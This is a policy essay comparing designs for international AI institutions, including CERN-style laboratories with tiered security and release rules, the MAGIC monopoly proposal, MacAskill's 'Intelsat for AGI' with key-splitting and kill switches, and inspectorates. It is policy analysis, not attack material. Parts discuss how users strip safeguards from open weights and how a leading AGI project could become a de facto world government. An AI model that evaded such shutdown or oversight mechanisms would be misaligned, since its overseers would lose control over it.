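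States that race ahead are a particular problem for CLAIRE, because it wants both European sovereignty and European competitiveness. An open model serves sovereignty in one important sense, since a hospital that has downloaded it can keep using it whatever a foreign company or government decides. But American and Chinese firms could download it too, so it would give European firms little advantage over them. Members would gain mainly from the researchers, who under the moonshot plan spend a fixed period at the center and then take home skills and contacts they couldn't get from publications.

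Some users of an open model will intend harm. One response, published by Princeton Engineering (2024), is that governments should act against misuse instead of restricting models, for example by cracking down on platforms that spread sexual images of people without their consent. This can work when the offender needs a platform that the law can reach, but it does little against a foreign army or a criminal who runs the model in private. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also notes that users can remove the safeguards from open weights with minimal effort.

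### A laboratory behind the frontier

A public laboratory might never face that problem, because its models might not be good enough for anyone to want. They would have to compete with free models as well as the companies' closed ones. The Centre for Future Generations observes that Chinese models already dominate open-weight AI, so a new public model that was worse would attract few users.

One reply is to spend enough to catch up. CLAIRE and euRobotics asked for about €100 billion over six years, or €16.7 billion a year, which they put at 12 times CERN's budget. Governments have funded much smaller efforts. CISPA's *ELLIOT* (2025) describes an open-model project of that name, which received €25 million from the EU for four years, to share among 30 organizations. The CLAIRE and euRobotics plan would cost more than 2,600 times as much per year. Governments have not agreed on a single site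 either. When the EU's scientific advisers proposed a version of the idea in 2024, they suggested an institute distributed across the continent. A European Commission source told Science|Business that states would struggle to agree on one location because AI is so sensitive. Hoos feared that a distributed institute would merely relabel existing programs.

Marcus and Hoos also hoped that public researchers would find a better method than companies were using. In 2017 Marcus doubted that company laboratories could teach machines to read well. In January 2024 Hoos thought language models were too unreliable for anything but trivial programming, and doubted that more data and computing power would help much. Companies have since built models that read difficult texts and write large programs. A public laboratory might still discover something the companies missed, but these forecasts are no longer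 a reason to expect it.

The advocates' argument is stronger for work that companies neglect. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance* (2023), Marcus argued that some problems, including AI safety, are too hard for a single laboratory and not profitable enough for a large company. Chatham House lists examples of such work, including tests of how reliably models behave, tools for auditing them and datasets that reveal harmful biases. The laboratory could produce these without having the world's best model.

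Even a second-rate model could be valuable to science if the laboratory published everything about it, including the training data and the failed runs. This answers the objection well, but it supports a much cheaper laboratory than the one CLAIRE wants. The cheaper laboratory would also do less to weaken the leading companies, because customers who needed the best model would still have to buy it from them.

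If the laboratory did catch up, misuse would become the more serious objection. Hoos argues that a public model would be safer than the companies' models because its developers would not be rushing to satisfy investors. That may be true of the model when it is released, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it.

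## The case for openness in tiers

A laboratory could reduce this danger by publishing most of its work and withholding only the models that would do serious harm in the wrong hands. The Centre for Future Generations has designed such a laboratory in two reports. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for it, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would be set up and run. The laboratory would try to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, with a budget of €30–35 billion for the first three years. EU countries would control it together with close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

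The 2025 team would create the laboratory under EU law to save the time needed to negotiate a treaty like CERN's, but a treaty body could use the same release rules. Those rules would cover dangerous results, a gap in CERN's Convention.

### Two security tiers

Each research program would begin with a three-month trial, in which its director refines the plan with independent experts. If the laboratory's leadership then approves the program, it also chooses a security tier.

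Most programs would go into the lower tier. They would typically involve universities and companies in several countries and share their results widely. Juijn and colleagues give the example of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Companies could use some of the lower tier's models only under license or through the laboratory's servers, so the tier would not be completely open.

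The upper tier is for sensitive dual-use work. The laboratory's own staff would do nearly all of it, often on secure premises. This tier would include any model whose abilities exceeded set risk thresholds, and some defensive programs, such as work on cybersecurity and intelligence gathering. A CERN-style ban on military work might partly exclude those programs.

For the security standards, Juijn and colleagues use a five-level scale from RAND, an American think tank. The lower tier would use levels 1 and 2, which should stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. The upper tier would use levels 3 and 4, which should stop criminal gangs, disloyal insiders and most routine operations by the world's best hacking organizations. Only level 5 is meant to withstand those organizations' top-priority operations, which have budgets of around $1 billion. A model too dangerous to release might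 well attract such an operation. Juijn and colleagues accept that the laboratory may later need level 5 or a third tier.

The upper tier would also house a unit that collects reports of AI dangers from companies and warns governments. The unit would be separate from regulators so that companies would not be afraid to report incidents. But it would belong to a laboratory that builds competing models, which might discourage companies from reporting just as much.

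Access would depend on membership too. Petropoulos and colleagues would let full members vote and use upper-tier models. Partial members would pay much less and get only the less sensitive research, along with products that run on the laboratory's servers. As models improve, more of the valuable work would probably move to the upper tier, so partial members would get less for their money.

### Three stages for releasing a model

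The tiers apply to research programs. For the most advanced models that come out of them, Petropoulos and colleagues propose three stages, which depend on how dangerous the models have become:

- At first the laboratory releases the weights, mainly to help small firms.
- When a model is too dangerous for open release, the laboratory licenses the weights to qualified firms in return for funding. The firms then sell products and services based on the model.
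- When a model raises extreme security concerns, the laboratory offers only structured access, through its own servers.

Licensing keeps the weights from the general public but creates more copies to protect. If ten firms hold a license, a thief could steal the weights from any of them or from the laboratory, so the model is only as safe as the worst-protected copy. The 2025 proposal would let the laboratory refuse licenses to firms with worrying ties to untrusted governments, but it sets no security standard for licensees. Earlier work would make governments meet strict cybersecurity requirements before they could see upper-tier research, and a charter could require the same of licensed firms.

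The three stages draw on *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, in which Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) looked for alternatives to open release. Meta had just released the weights of its Llama 2 model, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered their best models only through their own servers. With ordinary software, openness tends to help defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find flaws and programmers fix them. Seger and colleagues argued that highly capable AI would probably be different, because a downloaded model is easy to retrain, its flaws are harder to find and fix, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

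Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 argually did not yet pose the most extreme risks, but that some later ones would be too risky to release, "at least initially". In the meantime, developers could release a model gradually, give researchers and auditors structured access, and let the public take part in decisions about AI. They expected that some withheld models would become safe to release as society's defenses improved. The later three-stage scheme describes how distribution becomes more restricted as models grow more capable, but not how a withheld model could later be released.

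If companies release free models as good as the best closed ones, Juijn and colleagues would have the laboratory build on those instead of training every model itself. The free models would then be background IP, and their licenses could limit what the laboratory did with them. Meta has already restricted the license of one of its models in the EU.

### Who decides

A Member Representative Board would make the biggest decisions. Each member state would have one seat, and its voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, whose size the founders would negotiate. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer national representatives to scientists or business leaders because AI is already political, and governments without seats might use their influence in secret. The board would appoint and could replace the executive director. It would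 also approve important decisions on releasing models.

The executive director would run the laboratory day to day and choose the other directors. Member states would have little say over individual programs, since they might favor projects that helped their own companies. Companies could advise but would have no vote.

Two boards of independent experts would support the states. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory kept to its purpose. It would audit strategic decisions, publish parts of its findings and draft a Responsible Governance Plan listing events that would trigger changes in the laboratory's oversight. For example, if models became dangerous enough, the plan could require many more staff to have security clearances.

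The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on how widely to release particular models. The board and the laboratory's leadership would write a Safety and Security Framework, which would set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the protections that apply once a model crosses them. The states would have to approve both the plan and the framework.

### From a test result to a release decision

Suppose a lower-tier program and three universities train a model for drug research. The framework limits how much a model may help people do dangerous biology. Testers ask volunteers with basic training to plan a hazardous experiment, some with the model's help and some with only an internet search. The volunteers with the model do better by more than the limit allows.

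The framework now requires stronger protection. The director of security and the Scaling and Deployment Board share responsibility for applying it, so they move the weights to secure storage and end the universities' access. The leadership transfers the program to the upper tier, where the laboratory's own staff continue the work.

The leadership chooses a program's tier at the start, but a model can acquire dangerous skills during training. Restricting the model after that would be too late if a university already had a copy. The laboratory would therefore have to keep the weights of its most capable models on its own machines until it had tested them, even in the lower tier.

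The Scaling and Deployment Board next considers who may use the model. It rules out open release. Licensing the weights to a few drug companies would let them train the model further on their confidential data, but would also create more copies to guard. The board decides licensing is too risky and recommends structured access instead. The states agree, and the executive director sets up a team to run the service for drug researchers.

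The states might not agree, however. Suppose a decision needs two thirds of the weighted votes, and 60% favor open release. Neither side has enough votes, so the outcome depends on the default. The model stays closed if releasing it requires a two-thirds vote, but becomes open if withholding it does. Petropoulos and colleagues do not say which rule applies. Withholding is the safer default, but the charter should also set a date for a new vote. Otherwise a minority could keep a harmless model closed indefinitely.

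### Who sets the thresholds

If the limit in this example had been a little higher, the laboratory could have released the model to everyone. Juijn and colleagues describe the thresholds as "internally developed" and similar to those in AI companies' own safety policies. Petropoulos and colleagues add some outside control. The states must approve the framework, the laboratory must adopt any industry-wide standards, and the Scaling and Deployment Board audits whether staff follow the rules.

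The laboratory's leaders would still help write the limits for their own models. If they wanted a prestigious release, they could argue for a high limit, and the states might lack the expertise to object. The states would get much of their technical advice from the Scaling and Deployment Board, which would be auditing a framework it had helped write. The board could find that staff had ignored a limit, but it would be less likely to conclude that the limit was set at the wrong level. A separate scientific assessor with less of a stake in the answer could review the limits.

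Thresholds can also miss dangers that appear after the test, so Seger and colleagues want testers to consider how users might retrain a model. A threshold can be too strict if it ignores what freely available models can already do.

The Responsible Governance Plan would help the laboratory respond quickly. The laboratory's members would negotiate the triggers and the extra checks before they had an interest in releasing a particular model. But the plan can only cover dangers that somebody has foreseen. For example, a trigger based on biology tests would do nothing if the model turned out to be good at breaking encryption.

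### How secrecy could spread

The upper tier could easily end up protecting information that is valuable or embarrassing but not dangerous, because the leadership assigns whole programs to a tier. If an upper-tier team found that an expensive project had failed, the finding would start out secret even if nobody could use it to do harm.

The 2024 design by Juijn and colleagues already mixes safety with commercial secrecy. It would protect algorithmic improvements partly so that competitors could not steal them. This is a normal reason to keep a trade secret, but it has little to do with preventing misuse.

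Petropoulos and colleagues want secrecy to be the exception. The laboratory could close any program that hid information without a clear security reason. It would protect whistleblowers, publish safety assessments and disclose what its models can do, including models still in training. Managers could not influence which audit findings the Mission Alignment Board published. Programs would end after five to seven years, when the laboratory would normally release or license their main results.

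These rules discourage needless secrecy, but they give outsiders little power to end it. Few people outside the laboratory and its member governments would know enough to judge whether a security reason is clear. A university that thinks the laboratory has withheld a harmless result would have no right to appeal. Secrecy also doesn't expire automatically if nobody renews it, and five to seven years is a long wait in AI. A charter could instead require the laboratory to classify each result separately and an expert board to review each decision regularly, at intervals that depend on how quickly others are catching up.

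### The income from closed models

The laboratory would earn nothing from the weights it gave away, but it could charge for licenses and structured access. Petropoulos and colleagues expect income from structured access could exceed the programs' costs. The laboratory would therefore have a financial reason to treat a borderline model as dangerous.

Its members might have the same reason. Juijn and colleagues suggest a shareholder system, and two of the same researchers, Reddel and Pataki, wrote in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that it could pay dividends from commercial models. Suppose a model would earn €500 million a year in license fees after costs. A state with a 20% share could lose up to €100 million a year if the laboratory released the weights for free. That state would also vote on the release, and because votes depend partly on investment, the states with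 the most to lose would tend to have the most votes.

The laboratory would cost at least €10 billion a year. The 2024 team says that if the EU borrowed the money, the laboratory would have to be able to "pay for itself". That would require an enormous income, which each open release would make harder to earn.

The 2025 design weakens the incentive. Most of the initial money would come from firm advance commitments, mainly from the EU and its member states, and the laboratory would budget cautiously for license income. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on releases without answering to the executive director. Petropoulos and colleagues also generally prefer licensing to running a service, and would reserve structured access for rare cases. This makes the laboratory less likely to become an ordinary AI company, but if it relied on license fees, it might hand weights to firms when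 it should have kept them on its own servers.

The initial funding would also run out after about three years, by which time the models would probably be more capable and more valuable. Auditors might catch a director who exaggerated a danger to make money, but they would have more trouble with an honest disagreement over a borderline test. A charter could address the incentive by forbidding dividends from any model the laboratory withholds for safety. The income could instead pay for cheap access for people who would otherwise use the free version.

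### What the EU has adopted

In her political guidelines for 2024–2029, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. By December 2026, the Commission had launched or backed three schemes that each cover part of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted.

The largest is for computing. In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", as EUbusiness reported in *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The call's €30 billion is close to the budget in the two reports, but Juijn and colleagues wanted at most five computing sites, all serving one laboratory. A charter for a computing site would also need different rules, mainly on who may use the machines and who owns the models trained on them.

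The second scheme, Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), collects donations for scientists. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others made the first commitments in October. Donors can offer access to models, computing time, data or training. These donations could help researchers a great deal, but donors can give access to a model while keeping full control over it.

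The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) comes closest to a joint laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to the French presidential announcement *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). It combines public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be nonprofit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years.

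EFAI has about a thirtieth of the money of the laboratory in the two reports. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, gives its computing capacity as 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running continuously. The 2024 report asked for 400,000 chips. At that size, EFAI is unlikely to train the most capable models unless it finds a much cheaper method. It does plan to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world.

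Le Fil IA also calls EFAI an open laboratory. EFAI will need rules on whether "open" includes its models' weights and on who may withhold them.

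## The case for a closed project owned by member states

A laboratory could also do the opposite and keep everything important internal unless its member states vote to release it. Governments have seriously discussed such an arrangement once before, for atomic energy.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate to a new UN commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. He said in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that the authority should own or manage any atomic work, in any country, that could threaten world security, such as making material for bombs. Only the authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep safer facilities, such as research reactors, if the authority licensed and inspected them.

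Baruch thought a monopoly would make cheating easier to spot. If many countries run dangerous plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out what each plant is really doing. If only the authority may run them, a plant in anyone else's hands is a clear sign of trouble. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces this dispersal to an earlier American draft, whose planners wanted to keep any one country from ending up with all the plants if the authority collapsed.

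The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Baruch wanted to stop the great powers from using their UN Security Council vetoes to block the punishment of violators, and the Soviet government refused to give up its veto. The order of the steps also favored the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would surrender little in the early stages and could withdraw partway through. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, so that states would destroy their bombs before discussing enforcement. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any inclination to change its position during the next six months.

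The commission adopted the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the failure, including growing mistrust and conflicts elsewhere, so it doesn't prove that every such plan must fail. But any similar plan for AI would face the same dispute over who gives up what first.

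### A monopoly on advanced AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a similar monopoly for AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the valuable work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing, initially a trillion trillion (10^24) calculations. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs and restrict AI chip sales to non-member countries. Companies could still build specialized systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud.

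Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because they think testing a finished model may come too late. A model could become dangerous during training, so somebody has to watch training and be able to stop it. Competition also discourages caution, since a developer that spends a year making its design safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Without competitors, MAGIC could first build models that were only as capable as existing ones but provably safe. It would move on to more capable models only if that worked.

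The security rules are much stricter than anything at CERN. The most sensitive computers would have no connection to the internet, and each scientist would know only part of the work. Staff would accept monitoring of their private lives and could go to prison for revealing secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects.

MAGIC would keep even some safety research secret. For example, it would try to get the same performance from smaller models, because large ones are hard to understand. But a rival who learned the method could use it to make the largest models much more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists in member countries. A charter that required a laboratory to publish all its safety work would not account for this risk.

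Members would instead share the products of the technology, such as new medicines, after MAGIC had checked them for safety. Giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing. If MAGIC later built general-purpose AI that could do much of the world's work, members would share the profits too.

The MAGIC proposal has no rules on who owns the models or how members vote. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that includes MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but a monopoly with badly designed voting rules could easily end up under one country's control.

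### Who owns the technology in "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes many of the missing rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, and it includes a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

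The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to AI chip production. Taiwan also makes chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. China could buy shares but would not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one.

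The project would hire one or more AI companies to build its models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI and progress becomes very fast. The lead gained from the larger training runs is meant to let the project pause for a few months at that point without a rival overtaking it.

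Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 calculations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. To get approval, they would have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not do much AI research by itself. The monopoly is narrower than MAGIC's because a company could get permission to train a very large model for other purposes.

The organization would own the intellectual property in its work, including the models. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority of the votes for a list of major decisions, including choosing the company that builds the models, deploying a model, releasing its weights and passing intellectual property to a company. If the members can't agree, the weights stay secret and the organization keeps its property. The Centre for Future Generations' design lacks such a clear default.

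The ownership clause still needs revision. It covers "work done by Intelsat for AGI", although a contractor would do most of the work, and it has no rule for background IP, such as a trained model the contractor brings to the project.

A simple majority could decide whether to publish research papers and test results, because these are not on the list of major decisions. The United States would have a majority by itself.

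A non-member country would be "in good standing" if it had verifiably not trained models above the limit without permission and had not attacked members. Countries in good standing could pay to use some of the project's models through its servers, and could trade in products that AI had developed. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that broke the conditions for good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

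Countries in good standing would also share 10% of the equity, and with it 10% of the profits. Half would be split equally among the countries and half in proportion to population. If the project made a profit of $100 billion in a year and all of the roughly 195 countries qualified, each would get about $26 million plus about 60 cents per inhabitant. A country of ten million people would receive about $32 million, which would help but would not replace many lost jobs.

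### Splitting the weights among the founders

Legal ownership would mean little if the country hosting the computers could take the weights. MacAskill would therefore encrypt them and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed (six, if there were nine). In the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he suggests Shamir's secret sharing. The project could use this method to split the key that unlocks the weights, because a key is a single number and much easier to handle than the weights.

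The method relies on the fact that two points determine a line. Take a key of 7 and the line y = 7 + 3x, which has the value 7 where x is 0. Give one founder the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can work out the line and find the key. One founder alone cannot, because a line through a single point can have any value at 0. To require six founders, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine:

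y = key + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴ + ex⁵

It would choose the other five coefficients at random and give each of the nine founders one point. Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that five founders together learn nothing about the key.

This protects the weights in storage, but a data center normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machines then may be able to copy them. The project would put half its computing power in the United States, the country the split is mainly meant to restrain.

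MacAskill therefore adds kill switches, which would let the leaders of every founding country shut down the data centers, but concedes that the United States might not accept them. In a milder version, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. Doing so would reduce the project's computing power, but the United States could keep running the model on its own chips.

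The United States might also object to the split. It could block the release of the weights in a vote, but six of the other eight founders could still rebuild the key without it. It would probably demand a second layer of encryption with its own key. That concession seems reasonable, because the United States would still need five other founders to unlock the first layer.

### Who would control the votes

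MacAskill ties votes to equity, but gives no votes to companies or individuals.

| Owner | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Buyers of the shares on sale | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |

The United States could decide all ordinary questions alone. It could also veto every major decision, because other countries would have at most 48% of the votes. MacAskill intends this. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and letting the United States run the rest. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes a similar rule in the original Intelsat, where the United States held 60.1% of the votes but needed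 another 12.5% for important decisions.

If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just above the two thirds that a major decision requires. If one founder with an average share of 1.9% disagreed, the rest would have only 65.1% and would need support from other countries.

But not all the equity carries votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were excluded from the vote count, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would then have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could remove any remaining limits on its power.

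Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen, so other countries could prevent it by buying slightly more than one point. However, MacAskill would sell the shares in stages. If unsold shares don't count either, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes on the first day, before any other country had a chance to buy.

The draft treaty is also unclear about whether countries in good standing can vote with their 10%. It makes votes proportional to equity, which implies that they can, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If none of this 10% voted, the United States would start with 52/67 of the votes, or 77.6%. It would lose its two thirds if companies bought 12 of the 23 points.

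All these calculations use the rule in the draft treaty appended to MacAskill's proposal. Unlike the treaty, the proposal's main text also requires two thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* calls this kind of rule a concurrent majority, because a proposal has to win in more than one group. CERN's Finance Committee uses another version.

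With the extra condition, the United States would need the support of five other founders, however many votes it had. Even all five English-speaking founders would be one short. Any four founders could block a release of weights or a change to the treaty, although four with average shares would own only 7.5% of the equity. The condition limits American power more than the two-thirds vote does, so it belongs in the treaty itself.

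### One project with too much power

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that such a project could be dangerous because, if AI progress became fast enough, the first organization to build AGI could gain an overwhelming advantage and become a world government in practice. It might disarm other countries or stop them from building AI of their own. Whoever controlled the project's board would decide what the AI was trained to do.

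MacAskill and Hadshar take this as a reason to put several democratic governments in charge, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They think a private company would be worse, because its chief executive might control the AI personally. The draft treaty is also meant to limit what the AI will do for any one government. The members would agree on constraints for the AI's instructions, including one that should prevent it from being loyal to a single country or person.

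A coalition looks safer than a project under one government only if the other members can enforce their rights. The United States would have a majority of the votes and half the computers, and the contractor would probably be American. If a US president ordered the contractor to ignore a vote, the other founders could use their kill switches, provided the United States had accepted them. Otherwise, they could cut off chipmaking supplies, which would delay the next data center but would not shut down a model already running.

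The case for taking this risk also depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, the ability to pause for a few months is worth less, while the concentration of power remains. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the proposal, because an intelligence explosion driven by software alone now seems more likely to be fairly muted, and because companies may have enough commercial incentive to make AI do what people want. But in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill still argued that a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single actor.

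### The countries left outside

The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. India has nearly 18%, but would get only about 0.9% of the equity for free. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have seats on the board. MacAskill admits that this is unjust to most of the world, but doubts that the United States would join a project that gave it less influence.

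MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that adding more countries would bring a smaller benefit than it seems. A coalition of a hundred million people represents a hundred million times as many people as a dictator does, while expanding a coalition of several hundred million to the whole world multiplies the number represented by only ten or so. This is a good argument for preferring a coalition to a dictator but a poor one for leaving people out, because the number of Canadians with a vote does not protect someone in Nigeria who has none.

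They add that a worldwide democracy might be more open to authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% did. But 31% is still a large minority, and the voting shares would not change if one of those countries elected such a leader.

Time limits are a better answer. The draft treaty is an interim arrangement that must be replaced by permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the United States would negotiate those terms after the project had made it far more powerful, so the charter should include a fallback, such as a lower American share that takes effect automatically if the talks fail.

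Exclusion also makes the monopoly harder to enforce. China has strong AI companies and might prefer to compete rather than buy a minority share in an American-led project. The plan would cut China off from AI-related trade if it refused, but this might not stop it, since the Soviet Union built a nuclear bomb under considerable pressure. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws the lesson that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit everyone. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

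MacAskill's proposal is easier for the leading country to accept than the Baruch Plan, but not much easier for its main rival. AI is also harder to monopolize than nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments controlled early nuclear work, while private companies develop most AI and knowledge of it is already widespread. A closed project among allies therefore seems possible, but a worldwide monopoly would need China's agreement, and the plan gives China little reason to agree.

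### Secrecy without outside checks

A closed project can hide its mistakes along with its dangerous research. If MAGIC's staff thought a model was unsafe and their managers disagreed, the threat of prison would discourage the staff from telling anyone outside. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralizing and suppressing safety research could slow it, since a variety of independent groups would probably make faster progress. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although a network would be harder to secure.

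*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes internal checks for a project run by the US government. Technical staff would have to report to the leadership at regular intervals, each time computing power increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. A board of technical experts could stop the project from training a new model. Internal auditors would examine how managers handled risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

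Staff who disagreed could use a dissent channel. Someone else would argue their case so they could stay anonymous, and the channel would have to resolve disputes, not just record them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give the board its legal authority. In an international project, the treaty would have to grant that authority. Otherwise, the American majority could overrule the experts on anything except major decisions.

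These checks would catch some mistakes, but the people running them would all work for the project and might share its assumptions. Member governments would be more independent, and nine of them are less likely than one to agree on a cover-up. But they would all own equity, so bad news about a profitable model would cost each of them money.

Involving several governments also makes leaks more likely. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with many partners might be unable to stop the technology from spreading. The reply was that the project could limit its membership, require strong security and give founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. Countries with a share in the project would also have less reason to build their own AI. But each additional security measure leaves fewer people able to notice that something has gone wrong.

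Brundage warned that secrecy can also alarm countries outside the project. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, said that too much secrecy about the atomic bomb could cause an arms race with the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe expect secrecy to also play an important and perhaps harmful role in controlling later technologies.

A closed project could reduce these problems without giving away its weights. It could publish its safety tests unless they contained dangerous details, and admit outside inspectors bound by confidentiality. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an international auditing body as a possible addition to MAGIC. MacAskill's draft treaty does not provide for outside inspection or for publishing safety tests.

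## The case for an inspectorate that owns no AI

Some people would make outside inspection the organization's only job. Companies would keep building and owning AI, and the organization would check that they followed rules governments had agreed on. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This design suits their companies better than a joint laboratory, because they would keep their technology and face no new public competitor. But the two ideas can coexist, and Hassabis has also supported a "CERN for AI", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

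### Enforcement before research

Some campaigners for an inspectorate consider a CERN for AI a distraction. They doubt that the leading companies would ever merge into one project, so they expect a joint laboratory to be another developer, lagging behind the others. They want governments instead to agree on a few "red lines" that no developer may cross, then create an inspectorate to check that nobody does.

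The argument assumes that AI could cause a catastrophe within months or years, which leaves little time for a new laboratory to produce results. It also assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. People who expect slower progress, or who think that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, have less reason to put inspectors first.

The premise about research is only partly right, because enforcement needs research too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined how states could check each other's large AI projects and found that many of the necessary technologies did not exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to cheat. They also point out that a rule can be easy to verify and still fail to address the danger. For example, inspectors might confirm that a model scored below the limit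 on a test that measures risk poorly. Enforcement research should still cost far less than training a leading model.

Inspection treaties take years to put in place, which also counts against an inspectorate if time is short. The world learned how far Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program had gone after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's board approved stronger inspection rules in May 1997. The United States signed its version in 1998, but the president didn't send it to the Senate until 2002.

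The IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave it most of its present inspection work, although campaigners cite nuclear weapons as a case in which states agreed on the rules before building the inspectorate. An AI inspectorate could likewise start small. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assessed 24 of the agency's tools and rated a database of public information, such as company announcements and shipping records for chips, as one of the most feasible for AI. Researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The paper rated compulsory lists of the hardware in each data center low because no existing authority could demand them.

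### Leaving ownership with companies

If the organization only inspects, its charter doesn't have to address who owns AI, but governments may still worry about who profits from AI and who controls it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which companies keep the technology, and people and governments everywhere are encouraged to buy shares in them. Bostrom, a philosopher, calls this close to the status quo and does not claim great confidence in it.

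In one version, a single American company leads the field and sells shares on the stock market. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, may buy shares, up to a limit of perhaps 20% per country. Poorer people could benefit through pension funds, charities or governments that hold shares for them.

Foreign investors would want to know that the US government could not take the company. Bostrom proposes that the government promise, in laws and treaties if possible, not to nationalize it, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. The company would also put many of its data centers abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promise. Bostrom expects wide ownership to give some protection too, since powerful shareholders at home and abroad would lose money if the US government seized the company.

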